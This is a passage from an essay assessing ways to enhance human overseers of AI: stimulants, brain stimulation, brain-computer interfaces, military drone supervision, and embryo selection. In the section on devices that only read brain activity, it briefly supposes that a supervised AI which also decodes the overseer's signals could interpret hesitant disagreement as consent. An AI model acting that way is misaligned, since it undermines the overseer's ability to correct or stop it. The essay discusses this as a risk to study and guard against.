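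All three drugs made the players slower. According to Learning and the Brain's *This is Your Chess on Ritalin*, they averaged 9 minutes 13 seconds per game on the drugs and 7 minutes 17 seconds on placebo, and they lost more games by running out of time. When Franke and colleagues excluded games lost on time, players scored significantly better on methylphenidate and modafinil in the remaining 2,876. ECNP's *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release about the trial, compares the gain to playing white in every game, which raises the chance of winning by about 5%.

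Leaving those games out could bias the results, because the drugs themselves caused some of the losses. Players probably run short of time more often in difficult positions. If so, the analysis removed more games that players were likely to lose from the drug days than from the placebo days, which would make the drugs look better than they were.

Sources also disagree about how skilled the players were. Mainz University Medical Center's *The influence of stimulants on performance when playing chess* calls them high-performance tournament players, while Mihailov and Savulescu (2018), in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, call them amateurs. Mihailov and Savulescu suspect that the drugs only stopped players from moving too quickly, which coaches already teach beginners to avoid, and did not deepen their thinking. They doubt that professionals, who already know how to use their time,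 would gain much.

### Long watching or hard reasoning?

Oversight includes both kinds of work. Someone who approves an agent's commands all afternoon mostly has to stay interested, and methylphenidate can help with that. Auditing a complicated program for a hidden flaw is more like the knapsack problem, with many combinations to check and no signal when the answer is right. The evidence for using the drug on this kind of task is poor, especially for strong performers, whom an organisation would presumably choose for the job.

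Reviewers also have to do the two kinds of work together. A reviewer who stays alert may notice an odd command at the fiftieth prompt, but still has to work out that it reaches the shared server and that nobody can undo it. Laboratory tests of sustained attention usually omit this second step. In the psychomotor vigilance task, a common 10-minute test, people press a button as soon as a red signal appears, whereas a reviewer may have to recognize a dangerous command that looks like routine maintenance.

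Slower decisions could also cancel out the benefit. If overseers slowed down by the same proportion as the chess players, they would review about a fifth fewer items. In the earlier example, the share reviewed would fall from 10% to 7.9%, and the chance of spotting an error would have to rise from 0.6 to 0.76 to catch as many errors as before. But an overseer who approves 97% of prompts is probably deciding too fast, and a drug that made them hesitate might be worth the drop in items reviewed. A short delay before the "approve" button becomes active might have the same effect without a drug.

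No participants in these trials judged the work of an AI system, so the trials give no direct evidence about automation bias. A more persistent reviewer might check the system's suggestion more thoroughly, or might put more effort into following it.

### Overseers who are short of sleep

Stimulants have a much clearer benefit for tired people. Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*, tested 32 volunteers from the Dutch air force who had been awake for about 17 hours. On separate nights, each took 200 mg of modafinil, 300 mg of caffeine and a placebo just after midnight, then repeated attention tests until eight in the morning. Both drugs reduced the effect of tiredness on most measures. Modafinil lasted longer and was significantly better than caffeine on one attention test and on sleepiness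 eight hours after the dose.

Caffeine also appears to help people who are short of sleep. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, a meta-analysis of studies on sleep-deprived military personnel, reports an effect of 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.93) on complex tasks such as logical reasoning. That is larger than any of the effects in rested adults above, though the interval is wide. An organisation with overseers on night shifts would therefore need a good reason to use an enhancement other than caffeine.

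Responses to modafinil vary between people. In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2025) kept 11 Belgian student pilots awake for 24 hours, once on modafinil and once on placebo. Modafinil improved their vigilance at 2 a.m. and 4 a.m., and each pilot's benefit was very consistent across the repeated tests. An overseer might therefore learn from a few careful trials whether the drug helps them.

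In *Multidisciplinary cognitive performance optimization for mission-critical decision makers*, Brody (2025) argues for using stimulants more widely. Brody, a neurologist who treats senior US government and military staff, recommends considering a stimulant in nearly every case. One of his example patients, a composite of several real ones, is an Air Force cryptologist whose concentration fades after eight hours of a 12-hour shift, much as an AI overseer's might. Her plan includes methylphenidate on up to five days a week, treatment for insomnia, bright light in the morning, glasses and hearing aids.

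Even so, Brody puts sleep first, and writes that nobody yet knows whether stimulants help people who already sleep as well as they can. Some of his patients stopped taking them after 6 to 12 months of full sleep and did no worse. Because so many things changed at once, his clinical experience can't show how much the drug contributed. It does suggest that employers should review their shift schedules before considering prescriptions.

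### Side effects, dependence and misplaced confidence

Modafinil's common side effects include anxiety, irregular heartbeat, headache, insomnia, nausea and dizziness, according to *Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as "study drugs"*. Methylphenidate can raise heart rate and blood pressure, and Sambeth and colleagues cite reports of abuse and, more rarely, psychosis and depression. Short trials in screened volunteers tend to report few problems. The Dutch air force trial recorded no adverse events, but it excluded people with a history of psychiatric illness or sleep disorders, and some AI overseers will have such a history.

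Stimulants taken to make up for lost sleep can also disturb later sleep. The body takes about 12 to 15 hours to clear half of a dose of modafinil, so someone who takes it at eight in the morning still has half of it in their blood between eight and eleven that night. If they sleep badly, they will want it more the next day. Kay and colleagues warn that stimulants may hide the effects of lost sleep in the short term while the damage to health builds up.

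Dependence is a greater concern with amphetamine and methylphenidate, which people also abuse, than with modafinil. Reviews differ somewhat on modafinil. *Sleep deprivation*, a review of the effects of sleep loss and their treatment, reports no sign of dependence with long-term use but lists a potential for abuse. It adds that repeated doses may not prevent performance from declining during long periods without sleep.

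Misplaced confidence may be the most serious risk for overseers. Reviewers who know they are tiring can ask for a second opinion or stop for the day, but those who wrongly feel sharp won't see a reason to. In Van Cutsem and colleagues' trial, pilots' ratings of their own performance tracked their actual reaction times on placebo but not on modafinil. The trial had only 11 pilots, and part of the reason may be that modafinil kept their performance steadier, which left less variation to track. But the paper also cites earlier experiments in which modafinil made sleep-deprived people overconfident, especially in the first few hours, with a similar but weaker trend among rested people. Kay and colleagues describe a related finding in which strong performers did no better on stimulants, or even did worse, but believed they had improved. Employers should therefore not rely on overseers' own reports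 that a drug is working.

The largest gap in the evidence is on long-term use. Roberts and colleagues looked only at performance shortly after a dose, and they point out that the experiments do not reflect how people use these drugs. An overseer might take one on most working days for years. Nobody can tell from single-dose trials whether the benefit would last, fade as the body adapts, or turn into a deficit on days without the drug.

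### Electrical stimulation of the brain

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current, usually 1 to 2 milliamps, between electrodes on the scalp. The current typically makes neurons more excitable under the positive electrode (the anode) and less excitable under the negative electrode (the cathode). According to *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, sessions of up to 30 minutes are considered safe, and the changes in excitability can last more than an hour. In trials, the comparison group usually gets sham stimulation, in which the current is switched on only briefly or not at all.

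The US Air Force became interested in brain stimulation because many of its staff monitor screens. *Enhancing vigilance in operators with prefrontal cortex transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS)* tested the method on a 40-minute simulated air traffic control task that required people to detect rare critical signals. Those who received real stimulation at the front of the brain detected significantly more signals than those who received a sham. Nelson, McKinley and colleagues, in *Augmenting Visual Search Performance With Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS)*, then studied its effect on searching for targets, with cyber defence and drone operators in mind. These jobs are similar to AI oversight, so the studies are more relevant than most laboratory work on enhancement.

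Other laboratories have had mixed results. Hussey, Fontes and colleagues (2020), in *Combined and Isolated Effects of Acute Exercise and Brain Stimulation*, found no effect of stimulation on a version of Mackworth's clock test, the task that first demonstrated the vigilance decrement. They contrast this with the Air Force result and another experiment in which stimulation prevented a decline in sleep-deprived people. Their task was different, so this was not an exact replication, but a method that works only on one simulator would be of little use for other work.

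The wider literature is about evenly split on whether tDCS helps people detect infrequent targets. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites eight studies that found no effect and seven that found some benefit. Five of the eight stimulated the left front of the brain, and the review suggests that the right side may be a better target. It also reports that both anodal and cathodal stimulation of the left frontal eye field improved accuracy. This fits poorly with the simple account of how tDCS works, in which the two should have opposite effects.

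Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and Martín-Arévalo (2024), in *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, tested when stimulation helps. They used a ring of small electrodes to aim current at the right rear of the brain for about 28 minutes. The 120 participants had to spot the infrequent occasions when a central arrow was well out of line with the arrows around it, and half also had to stop a countdown whenever one appeared. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that stimulation would help people doing the arrow task alone, but it helped neither group. A benefit appeared only in data from 120 people in their earlier studies, who had done three tasks at once.

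If that pattern holds, stimulation would help least with the monotonous watching that overseers find hardest to keep up, and most when someone is already handling several tasks at once. But the finding depends on comparing a new experiment with older ones, and the explanation came after the prediction had failed. Someone would have to test all three versions in a single experiment before an employer could rely on the finding.

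Attempts to repeat specific results have also gone badly. *Chapter 7 Summary and general discussion*, from a doctoral thesis on tDCS and attention, describes a failed attempt to replicate a 2015 finding about the attentional blink, a brief lapse in which people miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession. Several analyses all indicated that the replication had failed, and the thesis's other experiments found no effects either.

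Meta-analyses report somewhat more positive results. Mihailov and Savulescu cite one that found a small but significant benefit when people combined tDCS with working-memory training. *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* pooled sham-controlled studies of a related method, transcranial alternating current stimulation, in which the current repeatedly reverses direction. There is little evidence on how that method affects vigilance. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes one study in which it slowed the decline in vigilance, but only when people worked at a time of day that did not suit them, and another that found no effect on detecting rare targets.

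Pooling studies doesn't correct their flaws, and it exaggerates the benefit if failed experiments stay unpublished. In *A Verification Report of Three Meta-Analyses*, Alsalti, Hussey and colleagues (2026) reproduced the pooled estimates from three analyses of whether tDCS helps people learn movements. This confirms the calculations, but it provides little evidence about whether the original experiments were sound, and none about tDCS's effect on vigilance.

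Brody would consider brain stimulation for his patients but calls the results variable. Researchers are still working out basics such as when to switch the current on. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Modulatory Effect of tDCS Onset Timing in Alleviating Vigilance Decrement*, explore using a person's brain waves to choose the moment. An organisation that wanted to stimulate its overseers today would have to work out the right electrode position, timing and workload itself, and would need a sham condition to know whether the stimulation had worked.

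## Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface (BCI) carries information, unlike the weak current in tDCS, which only changes how readily neurons fire. Today's devices pick up the brain signals a person produces when trying to speak or move, and turn them into text, cursor movements or mouse clicks. They serve people with paralysis, though some of their makers also hope to connect healthy people to AI. That would help an overseer only if exchanging information with the computer were the slow part of the job.

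### Reading signals out

One of the best-documented users is a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He is paralysed, and his natural speech is very hard to understand. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how he used a BCI at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years.

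Every BCI starts by recording brain activity. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of the man's brain that controls the muscles of speech, and wires through his skin carry the signals to computers on a cart. Neuralink's implant is wireless. A surgeon removes a disc of skull and a robot sews threads carrying electrodes into the brain, according to Ashlee Vance's profile of the first recipient in *LIFE* magazine. Sensors on the scalp avoid surgery but give a much blurrier signal. *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (Cavuoto, 2025) reports that a Carnegie Mellon University team has nevertheless used scalp sensors to let people move individual fingers of a robotic hand.

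Software then decodes the signals. When the man tries to say a sentence, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. A language model uses these estimates to find the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. Two other decoders turn imagined hand movements into cursor movements and clicks. Brain signals drift over time, so the speech software keeps recalibrating itself in the background.

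The output appears on a screen, where he can correct it, and a synthetic voice modelled on his own can read it aloud. The text depends partly on what he meant and partly on which words the language model assigned a high probability. He rated one decoded sentence, "very decision because you will see so many jokes", as mostly correct. A friend can ask him to repeat it, but one wrong word in an instruction to an AI system could turn a refusal into an approval.

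### Writing signals in

Sending information into the brain is much less developed, and most of the work aims to restore a lost sense. *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Science Corp was cleared in July 2026 to sell a vision-restoring eye implant in Europe. Neuralink's planned Blindsight device would instead stimulate the brain's visual cortex directly, using a chip with 1,680 channels. According to *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), an article on the fan site Tesla North, the company was ready to begin human trials in January 2026, subject to regulatory approval. The article compares the expected image quality to early Atari graphics, so an overseer with working eyes would do far better with a monitor.

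Writing a skill into the brain is harder still. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) gives the example of copying brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to fit the second pianist's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up learning but not replace it.

Factual knowledge matters more to an overseer than piano technique, but Jiang deliberately leaves open whether a device could write purely factual knowledge into the brain. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that screens already deliver facts quickly and that the hard part is understanding them. No existing device comes close to supplying that understanding.

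### How fast the best devices are

Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. In a common test, the user selects highlighted squares on a grid, and

bits per second = log₂(number of squares − 1) × (correct − wrong selections) / seconds

Each correct selection on a grid of 36 squares is worth about 5.1 bits. Card and colleagues' participant averaged 2.90 bits per second on grid tests, equivalent to one correct selection every 1.8 seconds on a grid of that size. Neuralink has reported more than 10 bits per second, or about two selections a second, for one participant in his first week, and says able-bodied mouse users manage 8 to 10 bits per second. These are the company's own figures for its best users, but they suggest that an implant can already match a mouse for pointing and clicking.

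For language, the comparison is less flattering.

| Method | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| BCI, attempted typing with both hands | 22 |
| Healthy person typing on a smartphone | 36 |
| BCI, imagined finger movements (Neuralink) | 40 |
| BCI, attempted speech in daily life | 56 |
| BCI, attempted speech with 1,024 possible words (2023) | 78 |
| Healthy person in conversation | 160 |

The figures for healthy people and the 2023 record come from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of the field. The 22 words per minute, from *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), was the top speed of one of two participants. That participant got 1.6% of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Neuralink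 hopes to reach 140 words per minute in a trial of speech decoding.

Card and colleagues report 56 words per minute and over 99% accuracy in their abstract, but these figures come from different conditions. When the man tried to speak aloud in formal tests, he passed 99% accuracy at about 31 words per minute. When he only mouthed the words, which he found less tiring, he reached about 50 words per minute at 96.5% accuracy, or roughly one wrong word in 29. In daily life, he rated 53% of his 183,060 sentences completely correct at first, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% mostly correct. The remaining 8% or so were wrong. He marked a sentence down even for "cat" instead of "cats", and long sentences have more chances to contain an error.

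This is a large gain for someone who cannot otherwise speak or type. The man held a full-time job throughout, so a BCI could let a person with paralysis work as an overseer. But a healthy overseer can already dictate at conversational speed, almost three times as fast as the man communicated.

### Who has an implant

By late November 2026, Neuralink had implanted its device in more than 30 people, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The first, in January 2024, was Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. The implant is still investigational, but the US Food and Drug Administration has now allowed the company to start what it calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI, the kind of trial that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible.

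China has gone further. On 13 March 2026, its regulator approved the commercial sale of NEO, an implant that helps people with spinal cord injuries in the neck regain some hand movement, according to Conventus Law's *China Clears World's First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use*. Fudan University, whose hospital helped lead the clinical trial, says the trial covered 32 cases.

All of these implants have a medical purpose, which affects whether their risks are worth taking. Core Memory notes that electrodes work better the deeper they go, but that deeper placement is more likely to damage brain tissue, and that scarring can weaken the signal over time. Someone who can't move or speak may reasonably accept these risks, but an overseer who can already use a mouse has less reason to accept them just to click faster.

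### Ten bits per second

Even with harmless surgery and perfect decoding, a brain-computer interface might not let a person communicate much faster. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compare this with a sensory input of about a billion bits per second. If both figures are right, people act on roughly one of every hundred million bits they take in.

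Typing shows how the calculation works:

bits per second = characters per second × bits per character

An expert typist types about 120 words a minute, which is 10 characters per second at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information on average. For example, "e" is easy to guess after "th". The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. Pressing a key harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't add to this rate because it doesn't change the text.

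The answer depends heavily on how much of the message counts as predictable. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, and the same typist would produce almost 48 bits per second. Xie and Alanwar cite estimates in between, about 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading, and warn that such figures are accurate only to about a factor of ten. Even so, none of these methods gives a figure near a billion. Musk's estimate of less than one bit per second is consistent with them because he averaged over a whole day, including the hours when people sleep or say nothing.

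The man with ALS communicated at about 4.7 bits per second, and ordinary conversation runs at about 13, when both rates are calculated by the typing method. Restoring his normal speech would almost triple his rate, but a further thousandfold increase would require a person who could produce information a thousand times faster than people do in conversation.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who study how the brain controls movement, object that the brain processes much more than 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's figure covers deliberate choices, such as which key to press next, but not the largely unconscious processing that keeps a person upright or lets them recover from a stumble. For that, the brain has to combine a great deal of sensory information and adjust many muscles at once.

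This is a good objection to treating the figure as a limit on the whole brain. It matters less for oversight, because deciding whether a command is dangerous is a deliberate choice of the kind Zheng and Meister measured. Experts do learn to recognise some problems at a glance, so part of their judgement may rely on faster, less conscious processing, but they still have to turn that impression into a decision.

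### Why a faster channel need not mean faster judgement

Jiang separates three things that people often call bandwidth: the capacity of the device, such as its number of electrodes; the number of distinct brain states the software can tell apart; and the rate at which a person can form, choose and confirm something they actually mean. Each can grow without the next growing in proportion.

The company Paradromics, for example, reports on its *Clinical Study* page that its Connexus implant exceeded 200 bits per second in a benchmark, which it puts at 10 to 20 times the rates in BrainGate or Neuralink trials. But the benchmark measures how much information the device collects, so a person using it to review code would not review 20 times as much.

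Adding electrodes helps at first because decoding becomes more accurate and the user has fewer errors to correct. After that, Jiang argues, the limit is how fast the person can make decisions. A skilled Rubik's cube solver makes only a few decisions per second, such as which face to turn, and the practised finger movements are automatic. A better interface could carry out each turn faster, but the solver would still have to choose the next one. Jiang also points out that the main brain rhythms have similar frequencies across mammals whose brains differ enormously in size, perhaps because the brain has to match the timing of muscles, which work at much the same speed in all of them.

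The argument about rhythms is suggestive at best, because it is little evidence of how fast a person could think with a different kind of output. Jiang accepts that people may have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that the body holds back, and that nobody has measured it. The case is strongest on confirmation. A BCI may detect a word someone is only reading silently, or an action they are preparing but will cancel. A device that acts on such signals without confirmation gains speed by treating passing thoughts as decisions.

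An overseer who wrongly stops an agent usually wastes a little time, while one who wrongly approves a command may destroy a database. A sensible interface might therefore act at once on a signal that seems to mean "stop", but require a slower, deliberate confirmation before it approves anything.

Speeding up a reviewer's output with a BCI would usually help little. Suppose a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each request, including one second for the click. A BCI that eliminated the click would raise throughput by 3.4%. In the earlier example of an overseer who reviews a tenth of the output, the share of errors caught would rise from 5.4% to 5.6%, about the same gain as from a drug with an effect size of 0.2. Throughput would rise by 25% for a reviewer who spends only five seconds per request, but that reviewer is probably already going too fast.

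Recording brain signals could also help by directly targeting the vigilance decrement, without requiring the reviewer to communicate any faster. Jiang lists fatigue, attention and error signals among the states that a BCI can detect. A headset that detected a reviewer's attention fading could suggest a break or send the next request to a colleague.

### What Merge Labs plans to build

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched publicly in January 2026. Its backers include OpenAI, Bain Capital and the video game executive Gabe Newell. It aims to connect people and AI to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience", according to Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026).

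Merge Labs's plan depends on ultrasound. The most ambitious electrode implants reach only a few millimetres into the brain and detect only nearby neurons. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres, and Sumner Norman, a co-founder, says it can still pick out details a tenth of a millimetre across. But on its own it mostly tracks blood flow, which lags behind the activity of neurons, so the company wants to give neurons proteins that would make their activity visible to ultrasound. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one might stay outside the head. Ultrasound can also influence brain activity, so the same approach might one day send signals to the brain as well as read them.

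Merge Labs hasn't said how it would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory presumes the company would use gene therapy, but notes that no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough, and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Like its rivals, the company would begin with medical trials.

So far, the company has presented a plan and a strong team, but no working device. Norman and another co-founder, Tyson Aflalo, previously ran a non-profit that used ultrasound chips to image patients' brains, and a third co-founder, Mikhail Shapiro, has published extensively on the underlying methods. That work makes it more plausible that the company could build a better brain scanner, but provides no evidence that the scanner would help a healthy person understand an AI's output any better.

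### The military case

Armed forces have more reason than most employers to care about fractions of a second. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (Enemark, 2025) examines plans for fighter pilots to supervise armed drones that fly alongside them. In the US version, one pilot might manage up to five drones. AI would do the flying and searching, while the pilot would give general orders and could take over when necessary.

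It is very hard for a pilot to oversee a drone's AI while flying a jet in combat. The AI might send the pilot targets in quick succession, including a civilian aircraft that it has wrongly labelled as hostile, and the pilot would have to notice the mistake. Enemark cites past cases in which operators of Patriot air defence systems failed to override the system when it misidentified friendly aircraft as enemies.

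Some analysts think BCIs may become necessary. In a 2020 report for RAND, a US research organisation, Anika Binnendijk, Timothy Marler and Elizabeth Bartels predicted that operators could use BCIs to send their thoughts to AI software and control several machines at once. BCIs might become "the only way to have humans remain effectively engaged" in wartime decisions made at machine speed. Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle argued in 2021 that operators linked to machines in this way could keep applying legal and ethical judgement, so that someone would still be responsible for what the weapons did.

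The case for enhancing commanders rests on ruling out the alternatives. Leaving decisions to the AI may be both dangerous and wrong, and slowing the AI down may let the enemy act first. The remaining option is to improve the human. This reasoning is much weaker outside war. A company that makes an agent wait while it reviews the agent's changes to its software may lose some business, but the delay does not expose it to military attack.

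Even in combat, BCIs could be the only option left and still not be effective. A pilot who has already spotted the civilian aircraft could cancel the strike sooner by thinking than by pressing a button. This would save perhaps a tenth of a second, roughly the time a command from the brain takes to move a finger, but decoding the command would use up some of that. Paradromics reports a total delay of 56 milliseconds at its highest data rate. A BCI that only speeds up the pilot's response would not help a pilot who has not noticed the mistake, which was the problem in the original example.

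### Enemark's reply

Enemark accepts that faster intervention could spare civilians. He notes that flying near the drones, instead of controlling them by satellite from another continent, already removes a delay of a few seconds, and a BCI might save a little more time. But he thinks two dangers outweigh this benefit.

One concerns what the pilot would experience. Enemark imagines a two-way link in which the drone's AI sends data straight into the pilot's brain. The pilot might come to feel at one with the AI, until the idea of "overriding" it no longer made sense. The pilot would then be following the AI while appearing to supervise it. This would be worse than ordinary automation bias, because someone who trusts a screen too much can be told to look again, whereas Enemark's pilot would no longer experience the AI's output as something separate to look at.

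An implant could also endanger a pilot after capture. Enemy forces are not allowed to attack a pilot they have captured and disarmed. But a pilot with an implant might still be able to summon a strike from a nearby drone, so the captors could reasonably regard the pilot as a continuing threat. They might kill the pilot or remove the implant by force. If captors couldn't tell who had an implant, they might treat every captured pilot this way. The pilot's own side could cut the link at the moment of capture, but the captors would have no good way to confirm this.

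Both arguments are about technology that does not exist, as Enemark acknowledges, and no experiment has tested whether a two-way link would have the effect he describes. People can also distrust what arises in their own heads, as when they doubt a memory or resist an impulse. Still, it takes effort to doubt a thought that feels like one's own, so Enemark's worry seems reasonable for any device that makes an AI's conclusions feel like the user's own thoughts.

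### Does the objection apply to a device that only reads?

Today's BCIs for speech and cursor control send signals out of the brain but not into it. A pilot with such a device would still see the drone's target list on a display, and an overseer would still read the agent's request on a screen. Enemark's argument about lost agency depends on the AI's output no longer reaching the person from outside, so most of it does not apply to these devices.

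After thousands of hours with a device that only reads brain activity, Card and colleagues' participant was still checking its output, and he corrected 23,566 sentences. This is some evidence that he did not confuse what the software produced with what he had meant. But he already knew what each sentence should say, while an overseer reviewing an agent's command has to work out what the right answer is.

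A weaker form of the objection still applies, because the overseer would rely on an AI decoder to communicate any disagreement. If the AI they supervise also did the decoding, it could interpret hesitant disagreement as consent, and the overseer might accept the result as their own decision. Using a separate decoder, and showing the overseer the decoded instruction before it is carried out, would reduce this risk but give up some of the speed.

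The argument about captured pilots, by contrast, applies fully to a device that only reads brain activity, because the outgoing signal makes the prisoner dangerous. A device worn on the scalp would avoid this problem too, since captors could take it away, but it would give the pilot a weaker signal for controlling the drones.

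## Embryo selection and gene editing

Most genetic methods act before birth, so they cannot enhance people who already oversee AI. One of these methods, embryo selection, is already on sale: couples who have in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can pay a company to predict each embryo's intelligence, then use the predictions to choose which to transfer to the womb. *Why 'great genes' matter for the American economy*, a newsletter essay, puts the price of such tests at up to $50,000. It attributes part of the demand in Silicon Valley to a fear that managing AI safely will require enhanced human intelligence.

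### How a polygenic score works

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. To find them, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their results on cognitive tests or their years of schooling. They give each variant a weight that reflects how strongly it goes along with better results. A polygenic score is a prediction made by adding up these small effects:

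score = sum over all variants of (weight × number of copies carried)

A person carries zero, one or two copies of each variant. To score embryos, a clinic fertilises several eggs, lets them grow for about five days and takes a few cells from each. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells, a company calculates the scores, and the parents usually see them alongside predictions of height and disease risk.

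The weights reflect upbringing as well as biology. Parents who carry variants linked to more schooling tend to have more money and education, and their children benefit from both. This makes the score look more useful for choosing between embryos than it is, because all of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same home. Comparing siblings removes most of the problem. Emily Merchant of UC Davis says the latest score for years of schooling accounts for about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* argues that the distinction matters little for most uses of these scores, but that embryo selection is an exception.

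### The expected gain

If parents transfer the embryo with the highest score, the average gain over picking one at random is

gain in IQ points = 15 × (expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws) × √(R²/2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score predicts through direct genetic effects, leaving out upbringing. The formula halves R² because full siblings vary genetically only about half as much as the whole population. The middle term is how far the best of *n* embryos is above the average one, in standard deviations. For ten embryos it is 1.54, so an R² of 0.05 gives 15 × 1.54 × √0.025, or about 3.7 points.

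| Embryos | Expected maximum | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.10 | R² = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 points | 5.2 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 points | 8.4 points | 11.6 points |

Real gains are lower because many couples never have ten viable embryos to choose from and because some transfers fail. If each transfer has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, and the parents transfer ten embryos in order of score until one succeeds, the expected score of the embryo that is born falls from 1.54 to 1.12 standard deviations above average. That cuts the expected gain from 5.2 points to 3.8, slightly less than five embryos would give if every transfer worked.

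The score also predicts less well outside the population in which researchers developed it. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* points out that most of the research has covered people of Western European ancestry, and Merchant says the schooling score predicts almost nothing among people of colour. If R² were 0.02 instead of 0.10, the gain from choosing among ten embryos would be 2.3 points.

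Parents may not choose the embryo with the highest polygenic score for IQ, since it may have a higher risk of heart disease. If they only rule out the lowest scorer of ten and pick at random from the other nine, they get a ninth of the gain from choosing the top scorer, or about 0.6 IQ points at an R² of 0.10. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern for disease, where avoiding high-risk embryos reduced risk much less than choosing the embryo at lowest risk.

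These figures are averages. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a child selected from ten embryos for the highest polygenic score, using a score with an R² of 0.10, would have roughly a 64% chance of outscoring a sibling whose polygenic score was average, compared with 50% without selection.

### Projections and company claims

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, projected a gain of 11.5 points from choosing one embryo in ten. They assumed a spread of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos, which corresponds to an R² of 0.5 in the formula. No score came close to that then or does now, so their figure is best read as what nearly complete knowledge of the genetics might allow. Even with that gain, they expected selection alone to have a significant but probably not drastic effect on society over 50 years.

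Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that selecting the best of ten embryos would gain at most about 9 IQ points. This upper bound is based on the share of variance in intelligence that common genetic variants could explain in principle, which was estimated at the time to be a third or more.

Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated that selecting embryos with the polygenic scores of the time would yield an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points. They also found that in large families with grown children, the child with the top score for height was usually not the tallest. Height is easier to predict than IQ, so this is discouraging for anyone who hopes to pick out the cleverest embryo.

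The companies now claim two or three times as much. Herasight claimed 6 to 9 points in 2025, depending on the number of embryos, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus advertises a larger figure from its September 2026 model, an average difference of 14.3 points between the highest and lowest scorers among ten embryos. Parents without the test would not deliberately choose the lowest scorer, so the more useful comparison is with an average embryo, which gives a gain of 7.2 points.

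The 7.2-point figure follows from the company's own data. Nucleus says that in a test on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, its model explained about 19% of the variation, and an R² of 0.19 gives 7.1 points in the formula. So the dispute is mostly about whether 19% is right and whether it would hold for embryos outside that sample.

Such figures differ partly because of measurement error. Suppose only 60% of the variation in results on a short test reflects real differences in ability. A genetic score that predicts 12% of the variation in results then predicts 20% of the variation in ability, and the gain from choosing among ten embryos rises from 5.7 to 7.3 points. The correction is reasonable because a child inherits ability, not a test result, but it makes the predicted gain depend on an estimate of the test's reliability.

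Outside experts are mostly skeptical. The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that selecting for a continuous trait like IQ has limited use. In *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, he calls an earlier Nucleus product inaccurate and confounded, though that criticism predates the current model. Porneso (2026) says in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that scientists are divided and that professional organisations call the companies' promises premature and reckless. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready to be offered as a clinical service.

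In September 2026, the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. It found no good evidence that the service could identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Identifying that embryo is harder than raising average IQ through selection, so a score that can't do it could still raise the average. Neither has yet been demonstrated in real children. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, observes that most of the data on polygenic embryo screening come from modelling, not clinical outcomes.

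### More embryos and repeated selection

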